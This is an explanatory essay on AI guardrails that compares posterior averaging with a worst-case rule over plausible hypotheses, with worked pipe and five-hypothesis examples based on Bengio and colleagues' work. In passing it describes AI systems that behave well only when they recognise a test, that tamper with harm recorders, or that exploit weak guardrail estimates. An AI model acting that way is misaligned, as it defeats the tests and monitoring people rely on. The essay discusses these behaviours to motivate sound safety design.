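# Worst case over plausible hypotheses versus posterior averaging for estimating harm probabilities

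## The problem: judging an action when several hypotheses fit the data

In AI safety, a guardrail is a check that runs before each action or answer of an AI system and blocks it if the estimated risk of harm is too high. The estimate depends on how the world works, and several hypotheses about that often fit all the available data but imply different risks. A proposed action may be harmless under one hypothesis and disastrous under another that fits the data just as well.

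When hypotheses disagree about how likely an action is to cause harm, two rules can turn their estimates into a single number. *Posterior averaging* takes the mean of the harm probabilities, weighting each by the credibility of its hypothesis. The *cautious rule* takes the highest harm probability among the hypotheses credible enough to count. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) builds guardrails of both kinds and proves that, under stated assumptions, the cautious rule is unlikely to underestimate the true risk.

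Developers test AI systems before release, but they cannot try every possible pair of query and output. Tests can reveal bad behaviour, but passing them doesn't show what the system will do in conditions nobody thought of. As Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a system may also recognise a test and behave well while it lasts. A guardrail only has to judge one action, in one situation, when the system proposes it.

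### Hypotheses, weights and harm

Here, a *hypothesis* is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations arise, which also gives each action a probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues call this a "theory". The *true hypothesis* is the one that generates the data, but the system does not know which one that is.

Bayesian inference gives every hypothesis a weight and revises the weights as data arrive. The weight before any data is the *prior*. In February 2024 Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, suggested setting it by length: write each hypothesis in some language, count the bits L in its description, and make the prior proportional to 2 to the power of −L. A hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival then starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to the data that actually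 came in. Prior times likelihood, rescaled so that all the weights sum to one, is the *posterior weight*, w. For hypothesis i and data D, Bayes' rule reads

w(i) = P(i) × P(D | i) / Σⱼ [ P(j) × P(D | j) ]

where the sum runs over every hypothesis j under consideration.

In an invented example, an automated controller has to decide whether to raise the pressure in a pipe that is either sound or has a hairline crack. It starts with weights of 0.9 for sound and 0.1 for cracked. A sensor shows a dip on 10% of days if the pipe is sound and on 30% of days if it is cracked. The sensor shows a dip on the first day. Multiplying each weight by the probability of a dip gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for sound and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for cracked, so the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. A second dip the next day makes the products equal, at 0.075 each, and both weights become 0.5. If the third day is quiet, the weights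 shift back to about 0.56 and 0.44. Philosophers call this kind of updating conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the principle with the assumption that the evidence is everything one has newly learned, so the quiet day has to be included too.

The calculation treats *harm* as a yes-or-no event, H. Each hypothesis gives the proposed action a *harm probability*, h. One way to compute h is to multiply the probability of each state that might follow the action, under the hypothesis, by the probability that the state counts as harmful, then add up the results. Suppose a burst is the only harmful outcome for the pipe, with h = 0.001 if the pipe is sound and h = 0.4 if it is cracked. The yes-or-no form works with almost any definition of harm, but it does not distinguish degrees of harm. A leak and an explosion count the same unless the designer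 makes them separate events with separate limits.

The guardrail refuses an action when the harm estimate exceeds the *rejection threshold*, C. With C = 0.05, the controller may raise the pressure in a sound pipe but not in a cracked one. Designs vary in what they compare with the threshold. The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), for example, withholds an output when its predicted harm exceeds that of abstaining by more than a set margin. Any such design still needs a single harm estimate, but after two dips the controller has two equally supported estimates, 0.001 and 0.4.

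### Why the data leave several hypotheses standing

Sometimes there is too little evidence to single out one hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. Looking in the shopping bag would settle the matter. More data does not always identify the true hypothesis, but it does under favourable conditions. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the candidate hypotheses all make different predictions, and the true one has some prior weight, then the posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis as observations accumulate.

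An agent's data seldom meet those conditions, partly because its own choices change what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues give a small example of what can then go wrong. In a version with specific numbers, two hypotheses start with equal weight, and each observation is a 0 or a 1. The true hypothesis gives the first observation a 10% chance of being a 1, while its rival makes a 1 certain. From the second observation on, both treat every result as a fair coin toss. If the first observation is a 1, the true hypothesis drops to a weight of 1/11 and its rival rises to 10/11. Further observations never change these weights, because both hypotheses give them the same probability. If the two also disagree about the danger of some later action, the system has to judge that action while giving the true hypothesis a weight of only about 9%.

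A deeper obstacle is that two causal models can agree on every observation and still predict different results when someone intervenes. *Comprehensive Review and Empirical Evaluation of Causal Discovery Algorithms for Numerical Data* (2024) illustrates this with three variables in a chain. In one model, P influences Q and Q influences R; in the other, R influences Q and Q influences P. Both models imply that P and R vary together and that the connection disappears once Q is held fixed. But setting R by hand would change P only in the second model, because in the first R is the end of the chain. The two models belong to the same Markov equivalence class, and according to *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025), no statistical test on observed data can single out one member of such a class, even with infinite data.

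This matters for a guardrail because an action is an intervention. The guardrail has to estimate the probability of harm if the system takes the action, but the data may only record what happened when nobody took it.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) puts a lower limit on the resulting error for models made of yes-or-no variables. Suppose two models both fit the data perfectly but disagree on 40% of the interventions considered. Whatever a learner concludes from observation alone, it will be wrong on average on at least 20% of all the interventions considered if the less favorable of the two models is true, because moving an answer closer to one model moves it away from the other. Collecting more of the same data does not lower the limit when the disagreement concerns situations that never arise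 in the observed data.

The same researchers trained ordinary image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the ink's hue was correlated with the digit's size. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but this did not show that they relied on shape. When the researchers edited individual digits, the classifiers' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of the edits, the same rate at which hue-based labels differ from them.

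Their remedy is to pick an intervention on which the surviving models disagree, observe the outcome, discard the models it contradicts, and repeat until no permitted intervention separates the rest. For the digit classifiers, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. Editing an image is safe, but in the pipe example, the experiment that would best separate the two hypotheses is raising the pressure, which is the action whose safety is in doubt. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for guarantees that do not rely on potentially harmful exploration.

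Hypotheses may also agree about every physical event but differ about which events count as harm, because people state safety rules in ordinary language, which is ambiguous. In his February 2024 post, Bengio argues against having people label examples of harm, since a system could too easily overfit the labels. He would rather describe the kind of harm in words, perhaps through a democratic process or a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and have the system consider every interpretation that is plausible given the record of human culture. Each interpretation then becomes part of a hypothesis and has a weight like any other.

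One pair of readings is especially awkward. H = 1 could mean that harm has occurred, or that the recording process shows harm. As long as the recorder works, both readings give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their weights stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Bengio and colleagues note that the problem gets worse if the recorder fails, because the data then follow the second reading, and the first, which is the one people meant, can be expected to lose weight, possibly a lot. An agent that can tamper with the recorder could cause harm that would not count as harm under the second reading.

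### Should the majority outvote a warning?

Ordinary training methods tend to settle on one hypothesis without anyone noticing, so the choice between averaging and taking the worst case does not arise. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which two explanations fit the data equally well, but only one predicts that an action is harmful. Standard training objectives reward fit, so a network can put all its probability on either explanation without scoring worse. If it settles on the harmless one, it will confidently rate the action as safe. The paper proposes posterior averaging instead, which keeps both explanations and averages their harm probabilities. It adds that this makes it possible to reject an action that is dangerous on only some plausible readings of a safety rule. That seems right for two explanations of equal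 weight, but it is less clear when the dangerous reading is one of many and the benign ones dilute its effect on the average.

The 2024 paper illustrates that harder case with a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the available data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. Someone proposes an action, and each member states the probability that it causes harm. Averaging these probabilities gives every member an equal vote. This works if the majority agrees with the member who is right, but if that member foresees harm and most of the others don't, the committee approves a dangerous action. Acting on the highest stated probability prevents this. Because the correct member is on the committee, the highest probability is at least as high as theirs, so if it falls below the threshold, the true probability of harm does too.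 Real hypotheses are not all equally credible, so the paper then adjusts the calculation for how plausible each theory is, given its prior and its fit to the data.

Bengio had reached a similar rule a few months earlier from the way people hesitate. Someone about to act may think of a way the world might be that fits everything they know and in which the action ends in catastrophe. They usually pause, and sometimes look for a safer path even though it will delay or reduce the reward. They do not usually work out the exact probability of the catastrophe and average it against the reassuring possibilities. Bengio wants an AI system to produce such thoughts deliberately. Given a proposed action, it would assume that harm follows and search for plausible hypotheses under which that would happen. If any plausible hypothesis predicts major harm, the system rejects the action. The justification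 is the same as for the committee. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones and none of them predicts harm, the true one does not either.

Both examples assume that the true hypothesis is among the candidates. Bengio regards its absence as the serious danger, since a system that gives a hypothesis almost no weight will hardly ever sample it and so may never discover the omission. He is less worried about a false hypothesis that passes for plausible, because under his rule it can only make the system too careful. Averaging does not correct for a missing hypothesis either. A related gap remains in LawZero's 2026 work, which guarantees safety relative to the posterior but leaves open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the hazards.

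If the candidates do include the truth, the two rules differ in how they treat a credible minority of hypotheses that predict danger. Posterior averaging weighs their predictions against the majority's, while the worst-case rule acts on the most harmful prediction. The argument for averaging is that the weights carry information. If the weights are well calibrated, a hypothesis with a tenth of the weight is wrong nine times in ten, and a guardrail that blocks an action whenever such a hypothesis predicts harm will refuse many harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues concede that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still rate harmless actions as harmful. The argument for the worst-case rule is that one mistake can be much worse than the other. Refusing a safe action usually means delay or a lost benefit, whereas a large enough catastrophe leaves no chance to try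 again. How far this justifies the worst-case rule depends on how credible a hypothesis must be to block an action.

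## Averaging over hypotheses, and how it can hide a dangerous one

Written as a formula, the harm estimate under posterior averaging is

P(H = 1 | x, D) = Σᵢ w(i) × h(i)

where x is the proposed action and its circumstances. Statisticians call the method Bayesian model averaging. For the pipe, the starting weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 0.04, so a controller with C = 0.05 may raise the pressure. The first dip lifts the average to about 0.10 and the second to about 0.20, and the controller has to refuse.

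### The case for averaging

Analysts often pick one model and proceed as if it had generated the data. In *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) warned that this habit makes inferences overconfident and decisions riskier than people think. Averaging over models accounts for uncertainty about which model is right. In their examples it also predicted new data better, though not always by much. One example sorted patients with cirrhosis into risk groups. Of the patients classed as high-risk by averaging, 81% died, compared with 75% of those classed as high-risk by a stepwise selection method and 72% of those classed as high-risk by the single most probable model. A discussant of the paper calculated that these figures had standard errors of five to six percentage points and called the result "hardly a rousing victory".

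The mathematical argument for averaging is stronger. It starts from scoring rules, which penalize a forecaster based on the stated probability and what then happens. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if forecasters can minimize their expected penalty only by stating exactly what they believe. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, in 1950. His penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The other standard choice, log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

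Both are easy to check for a yes-or-no event. If harm has probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected log loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression in q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is also lowest at q = p. Suppose the posterior weights are right, so that, for example, hypotheses with a weight of 4% turn out to be true 4% of the time. Then the probability of harm, given the information the system has, is the weighted average. Stating a higher number out of caution makes the expected score worse, just as stating a lower one does.

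Other results also favor averaging. Fragoso and Louzada (2015) credit Madigan and Raftery with showing that averaged predictions have a lower expected log loss than those of a single model. In *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*, Le and Clarke (2022) studied six kinds of averaging, including Bayesian averaging, and identified conditions under which each predicts at least as well as any of the models it combines, given enough data.

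The average is also the right probability to use for minimising expected loss. If harm causes a loss of L under every hypothesis, the expected loss from acting is the sum of w × h × L over the hypotheses, which is L times the average. For a given average, this sum is the same however widely the hypotheses disagree.

The average also doesn't depend on how finely someone divides the hypotheses. After two dips, the cracked-pipe hypothesis has a weight of 0.5 and contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the average. An engineer could split it into two variants, one with a crack near the valve and one near a joint. If each had a weight of 0.25 and the same harm probability as the original, together they would still contribute 0.2. A rule that counted only hypotheses with a weight above 0.3 would include the original but drop both variants.

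These arguments assume that the true hypothesis is among the candidates. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, call Bayesian model averaging flawed when this assumption fails. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent draws from one distribution, the posterior then tends to settle on the candidates closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts data from another. Those candidates predict ordinary observations better than the others do, but they may still be badly wrong about a rare harm. Yao and colleagues recommend *stacking*, which chooses weights that make the combined forecast predict well on observations left out of the fitting. This helps with events that occur often enough to leave some out, but catastrophes are too rare for that.

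### Dilution in a worked example

The following invented example has five hypotheses about a proposed action, each with a prior weight of 0.2. Because the priors are equal, the posterior weights depend only on how well each hypothesis fits the data.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight w | Harm probability h | w × h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.00050 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.00060 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.00015 |
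| 4 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.02400 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00950 |
| Average | | | 0.03475 |

The average is about 0.035, so a guardrail with C = 0.05 allows the action. But the chance of harm is 60% under hypothesis 4, which has a weight of 4%, and 95% under hypothesis 5. This *dilution* occurs because the benign hypotheses hold most of the weight, so hypothesis 4 adds only 2.4 percentage points to the estimate. A hypothesis can never add more than its own weight, so with C = 0.05, one with a weight of 4% cannot block the action by itself, even if it predicts harm with certainty.

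The average does reflect the warning here, since hypotheses 4 and 5 supply about 96% of it. But it hides how widely the hypotheses differ. None of the five puts the risk anywhere near 3.5%. Under each one, the action is either nearly safe or will probably cause harm. The average would be the same if all five put the risk at exactly 3.5%.

The difference matters when many copies of a system act alike. If a million copies take this action on the same day, the average implies about 35,000 harmful outcomes, but hypothesis 1 predicts about 1,000 and hypothesis 4 predicts 600,000. The expected number is still the right one to use if the total harm is just the sum of the individual harms. But a society might be able to cope with a thousand such accidents and not with hundreds of thousands. In that case, a guardrail that checks each action separately, using the same 3.5% estimate, will miss the main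 danger, which is that so many actions may cause harm at once.

Dilution can also come from how the hypotheses are listed. Splitting a hypothesis into variants leaves the average unchanged only if the variants divide its prior weight among them. Suppose a designer lists ten variants of hypothesis 1, all fitting the data equally well, and gives every item on the longer list the same prior. The benign group then gains weight merely because it has more entries, and the average falls from 3.5% to about 0.7% without any new evidence. A system that generates its own hypotheses could do the same by accident if it produced many versions of a familiar, harmless hypothesis and only one version of an unusual, dangerous one.

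### Dangers that the best model misses

In this example, averaging is more cautious than using the best single model. Under Hypothesis 1 alone, the risk is 0.1%, and the average is about 35 times higher. The gap can be far wider when the best model gives an extremely low probability.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the probability that a reader needs is

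P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term, which covers the possibility that the report is wrong, is then one in a million. It makes up nearly all of the total, which is just over one in a million, or about a thousand times the report's figure.

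A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis that put the raw retraction rate for biomedical papers at about 6 in 100,000, but estimated that it would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription. These rates are for published science in general, and writers of risk reports may take more care, but they make one in a billion hard to believe for any single argument.

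When an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so the possibility of a flaw raises the total. For ordinary estimates, Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw could just as well mean the true risk is lower. The correction matters little for moderate risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar point about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. The physicist Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10 to the power of −40. With the same two chances of one in a thousand as before, the total would again be about one in a million, and lowering Mangano's figure further would not change that.

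The second term in the formula works like one more hypothesis, "the analysis is wrong", with its own weight and harm probability. A guardrail gets this protection only if its designer includes that hypothesis. Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into an inadequate theory, an inadequate model and a mistaken calculation. A list of rival hypotheses about the world may cover some failures of the first two kinds, but it does not cover a bug in the guardrail's own code.

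### Is the threshold simply too high?

A defender of averaging can reply that the estimate of 3.5% in the worked example was fine and the threshold was wrong. Suppose harm costs L and refusing the action costs c, which includes any benefit lost. If the average is p, letting the action through has an expected cost of p × L. Refusing is therefore better whenever

p > c / L

A threshold of 0.05 makes sense only if harm is 20 times as bad as refusal. If harm is more than about 29 times as bad, the threshold falls below the average of 0.035, so the action is refused. If harm is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01. The action would be allowed under the first three hypotheses, but the other two raise the average enough to refuse it, which is what critics of dilution want.

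For a catastrophe, the threshold c/L is tiny. If refusing costs $1,000 in delay and the harm would cost $1 billion, the threshold is one in a million. A hypothesis that gives harm a 60% probability then needs a weight of only about 1.7 in a million to block the action by itself. On this view, dilution happens when someone applies a threshold meant for small accidents to a catastrophe.

The defence works for the numbers in the table. It also separates how likely harm is from how much it matters, whereas a deliberately inflated probability would mix the two. The guardrail proposed in the 2025 paper on superintelligent agents by Bengio and colleagues fits this separation, since it computes the probability of various harms and then allows or refuses the action according to people's tolerance for risk.

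Very low thresholds are open to the objection known as Pascal's mugging, which is that if tiny probabilities count, a big enough claimed disaster could rule out almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses how the public should assess large risks, replies that this hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim there are far from tiny. That may be true of AI development as a whole, but a guardrail has to judge single actions, most of them routine, and for these the probability of catastrophe should be very small.

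Treating harm as a yes-or-no event gives some protection, because the designer sets L and a hypothesis that predicts a worse disaster cannot raise it. But an entry for "the analysis is wrong" puts a minimum on every estimate. With the figures from *Probing the Improbable*, no action can score below about one in a million, so a guardrail with a threshold of one in ten million would refuse every action. Ord and colleagues propose adding independent arguments, since two are less likely to both be flawed than one alone, and accepting the remaining doubt once it is small enough relative to the stakes. A guardrail would then need independent checks on the same action, which take a lot of resources if they have to run before every step.

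### How exact are small weights?

The main reply to the defence is that a threshold of one in a million requires probabilities that are accurate at that scale. A dangerous hypothesis can block an action if its weight is one in 100,000 but not if it is one in ten million, and few methods can reliably tell these weights apart.

The prior is one source of error. In the worked example, all five hypotheses start with equal prior weight. With the same data, the average would be about 0.5% if hypotheses 4 and 5 had each started with a tenth of the weight of the others, and about 23% if they had each started with ten times the weight. Under the prior based on description length, a factor of ten corresponds to a little over three bits, and changing the language the hypotheses are written in could easily make that much difference. More data would normally make the prior matter less, but not if the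 hypotheses agree about everything the system gets to observe.

A Bayesian can respond by averaging over priors too. If they give the equal prior and the two lopsided ones the same initial credence, and update that credence on the data as well, the average is about 4.1%, which is a little higher than before but still below 5%. The calculation is coherent, but the same problem recurs, because the answer now depends on which priors they include and how much credence they give each one.

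Approximate inference adds another kind of error. Real systems have too many hypotheses to list, so a common approach is to sample them with probability proportional to their weight. If a system draws 50 hypotheses from the worked example, it has about an 8% chance of drawing neither hypothesis 4 nor 5, in which case its estimate falls between 0.1% and 0.2%. Even a thousand draws would have a 99.9% chance of missing a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million. These figures assume perfect sampling, but a discussant of Hoeting and colleagues' paper reported that, in some complex regression problems, a standard sampling method tends to get stuck around one group of models and fail to reach the others.

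Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior instead, which makes the estimates fast after training. Proper scoring rules give such a network the right target, but they barely penalise large relative errors in tiny probabilities. If the true probability of harm is one in a million and the network estimates one in a billion, its expected log loss rises by only about 0.000006 per forecast, and its expected Brier penalty by about a millionth of a millionth. A network could therefore underestimate the probability of a catastrophe by a factor of a thousand and still have an almost perfect score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to suit the application. Log loss is the better choice here, but neither rule weights errors by the harm they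 would do.

Even a calibrated guardrail may be unable to tell dangerous actions from safe ones. Forecasters are *calibrated* if events they put at 4% happen about 4% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, observe that weather forecasts taken from historical averages are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning they are too vague. A guardrail that gave every action the overall accident rate as its probability of harm would have the same fault.

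The errors may not be random, because an agent may learn to exploit weak spots in the guardrail's estimates. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to rule this out. An agent that submits many candidate actions and carries out one that passes will tend to end up with actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates, even if it does not intend to deceive anyone. Lowering C leaves some room for error, but how much is enough depends on how wrong the small weights might be, which the designer does not know.

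The 2025 paper appeals to the precautionary principle for cases where the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood is very hard to establish. In these cases, the expected-cost rule still gives a precise threshold, but the estimate compared with it may be off by several orders of magnitude. The cautious rule does not need exact weights because it uses them only to decide which hypotheses count. If hypothesis 4 counts, the rule blocks the action in the worked example whether that hypothesis has a weight of 4% or 40%.

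## Taking the worst case over plausible hypotheses

Whether hypothesis 4 counts depends on the *plausibility threshold*, α, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. For each proposed action, the cautious rule works as follows:

1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight, heaviest first, breaking ties in any fixed order.
2. Go down the list, adding up the weights. Keep hypothesis n if its own weight is at least α times the summed weights of hypotheses 1 to n.
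3. Find the highest harm probability, h, among the hypotheses kept.
4. Refuse the action if this number exceeds the rejection threshold, C.

The hypotheses that survive step 2 make up the *plausible set*. In symbols, hypothesis n belongs to it if

w(n) ≥ α × [w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n)]

The five hypotheses in the worked example are already in order of weight, with running totals of 0.50, 0.80, 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00. Dividing each weight by its running total gives ratios of 1, 0.375, 0.158, 0.0404 and 0.01. A hypothesis is in the plausible set if its ratio is at least α, so with α = 0.03 the first four are in. Hypothesis 4 has the highest harm probability of these, 0.60, which is far above C = 0.05, so the guardrail blocks the action that averaging allowed.

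The ratios never rise further down the list, because the running total grows while the weights do not, so a guardrail can stop at the first hypothesis that fails. The set is never empty, because the heaviest hypothesis has a ratio of 1 and always passes. The set is also finite, even if the list of hypotheses is not. Bengio and colleagues show this by noting that each further member multiplies the running total by at least 1/(1 − α), which cannot go on forever because the total cannot exceed 1. A shorter argument also shows that the set has at most 1/α members. The last of N members is the lightest, so the running total is at least N times its weight. Its ratio is therefore at most 1/N, and it passes only if N is at most 1/α. With α = 0.03, the set never has more than 33 members.

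A simpler cut would keep every hypothesis whose weight is at least α. In the worked example this would make almost no difference, because the running total has already reached 0.99 at hypothesis 4. It would matter if the weight were spread thinly, for example over a thousand hypotheses with a weight of 0.1% each. With α = 0.03, the simpler cut would keep none of them, and the guardrail would have nothing to take the maximum of. The cut with the running total would keep 33, chosen by the tie-break, and ignore the other 967, quite possibly including the correct one. Keeping all thousand would require an α of 0.001 or less.

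### How the estimate jumps

In the worked example, the estimate depends on α as follows.

| α | Plausible set | Harm estimate | Verdict at C = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.375 | Hypothesis 1 | 0.001 | Allow |
| Above 0.0404, up to 0.375 | Hypotheses 1 and 2, or 1 to 3 | 0.002 | Allow |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.0404 | Hypotheses 1 to 4 | 0.60 | Refuse |
| 0.01 or less | All five | 0.95 | Refuse |

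At α = 0.05 the action passes with an estimate of 0.002, and at α = 0.005 the estimate is 0.95. If α falls from 0.041 to 0.040, the estimate rises three-hundredfold on the same data. The rejection threshold C hardly matters, since any value between 0.002 and 0.60 gives the same verdicts. At α = 1, the rule uses only the single best hypothesis. As α approaches zero, the rule considers every hypothesis and uses the highest harm estimate, however poorly the data support the hypothesis behind it.

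New data can cause the same jump. Suppose α is 0.03 and the next observation is 70% as likely under hypothesis 4 as under each of the others. The weight of hypothesis 4 falls from 0.04 to about 0.028, so it leaves the plausible set and the worst-case estimate drops from 0.60 to 0.002. The posterior average falls only from 0.035 to 0.028.

Under any yes-or-no rule, a small change can flip the decision, and with averaging this happens where the average crosses C. But an operator who sees an average just below C knows that the decision was close. Under the cautious rule, an operator who sees an estimate of 0.002 can't tell that a hypothesis with a 60% chance of harm fell short of the plausibility cutoff by a fraction of a percentage point. A designer who uses the cautious rule would benefit from logging the most probable hypotheses that it excludes, along with their harm probabilities.

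### Four ways to combine weight and harm

The maximum over the plausible set is one of four related tests that Bengio and his collaborators proposed in 2024. The other three use the product w × h in different ways.

In his February post, Bengio proposed rejecting an action if the system finds a hypothesis for which the joint probability of the hypothesis and harm, w × h, exceeds a threshold. In the worked example, the largest product is hypothesis 4's, at 0.024, so the action passes at a threshold of 0.05. This *joint test* can never be stricter than averaging at the same threshold, because the largest product cannot exceed the sum of the products. It can be much laxer. If a hundred hypotheses with a weight of 0.001 each all predict certain harm, they add 0.1 to the average, but each product is only 0.001. The joint test is more cautious than averaging only if its threshold is much lower.

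The product is useful for searching, though. If a system samples hypotheses on the assumption that harm will follow, it draws each one in proportion to w × h. In the worked example, it would draw hypothesis 4 about 69% of the time and hypothesis 5 about 27%, compared with 4% and 1% if it sampled by weight alone. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at a low "temperature", which favors the highest-scoring hypotheses still more. For example, sampling in proportion to the square of the product raises the share of hypothesis 4 to about 86%. If even a long search finds no plausible hypothesis that predicts harm, that is evidence that none exists, but not proof. Bengio would prefer a neural network that constructs a mathematical proof, an approach he credits to his collaborator David Dalrymple.

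Proposition 3.3 of the 2024 paper also selects the hypothesis with the largest product, but uses that hypothesis's h as the estimate rather than the product. In the worked example, this gives 0.60. The proposition applies to independent draws from one distribution, and its bound holds once there is enough data.

This test needs no α because it compares the hypotheses with one another. The largest product among the benign hypotheses is 0.0006, from hypothesis 2. If there were only one dangerous hypothesis, with h = 0.60, it would need a weight of just over 0.1% to exceed that product and set the estimate. The safer an action looks under the benign hypotheses, the less weight a dangerous hypothesis needs. If the benign hypotheses all put the risk at one in a million or less, a hypothesis that predicts certain harm can set the estimate with a weight of about one in a million. This is a problem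 for a guardrail that mostly evaluates routine actions. But the test doesn't always select the most alarming hypothesis, and here it doesn't select hypothesis 5.

Proposition 4.3 drops the assumption of independent draws. It divides the largest product by δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Here δ is the *failure probability*, the chance over possible data that the bound does not hold. Every hypothesis in the example has a prior of 0.2, so with δ = 0.1 the result is

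0.024 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 1.2

A bound of 1.2 on a probability gives no information, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. Accepting a higher failure probability δ lowers the bound. With δ = 0.5 it is 0.24, but then it may fail half the time, and even as δ approaches 1 it stays above 0.12. A guardrail with a threshold of C = 0.05 would therefore block the action for any δ.

The formula shows how low the joint test's threshold has to be. Comparing the result with C is the same as comparing the largest product with C × δ × prior, which here is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001. The products for hypotheses 4 and 5 are both well above that.

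The cautious rule is Proposition 4.5, which also applies without independent draws. Its estimate is the harm probability under one of the hypotheses, so it cannot exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues consider its conclusion much stronger than that of Proposition 4.3, but they add that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. Part of the difficulty is that the guardrail must search the whole set before allowing an action, to check that the risk is not above C under any hypothesis in it. Refusing an action requires only one dangerous hypothesis with a weight of at least α, which is sure to be in the set because the running total never exceeds 1.

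Each of these tests requires exact values of w and h. Bengio and colleagues call the source of these values a Bayesian oracle, and a co-author who introduced the paper online agreed that getting one is the hard part.

### Splitting a hypothesis

Even with a perfect oracle, the cautious rule can miss a danger when one hypothesis is split into several. Suppose hypothesis 4 covers four situations that differ only in a detail that affects neither the data nor the danger, such as which side of a pipe has the crack. The designer lists them separately, each with a weight of 1% and a harm probability of 0.60. The average stays at 0.035, but each variant now has a ratio of about 0.01, so with α = 0.03 all four drop out of the plausible set. The worst-case estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.002, and the guardrail allows the action.

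| Test | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior averaging | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Joint test | 0.024 | 0.0095 |
| Proposition 3.3 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Proposition 4.3, δ = 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Cautious rule, α = 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.002 |

Only the average stays the same. The estimate under Proposition 3.3 goes up because hypothesis 5 now has the largest product. It would fall to 0.002 if the designer split both dangerous hypotheses finely enough, say hypothesis 4 into fifty variants and hypothesis 5 into twenty. The figure of 1.9 for Proposition 4.3 assumes that one of the variants is true, so it uses that variant's prior of 0.05.

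Splitting a harmless hypothesis can have the opposite effect. With α = 0.05, the original list gives an estimate of 0.002. If the designer divides hypothesis 1 into fifty variants of 1% each, hypothesis 2 ranks first and the running total at hypothesis 4 is 0.49. Hypothesis 4's ratio doubles to about 0.08, so it enters the plausible set and the estimate rises to 0.60. All fifty variants of hypothesis 1 drop out of the set, although together they hold half the posterior weight.

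The result thus depends on what counts as one hypothesis, and there is no neutral way to decide that. Every hypothesis leaves some details open and averages over them. The 60% under hypothesis 4 might be the average of two equally likely variants, one in which harm is certain and one in which it has a 20% chance. With α = 0.015, listing these separately raises the estimate from 0.60 to 1. The cautious rule averages within each hypothesis and takes the worst case only between hypotheses, so splitting or merging hypotheses changes which disagreements it averages and which it resolves by taking the worst case. The data cannot show how to group the variants if they all predict the same observations.

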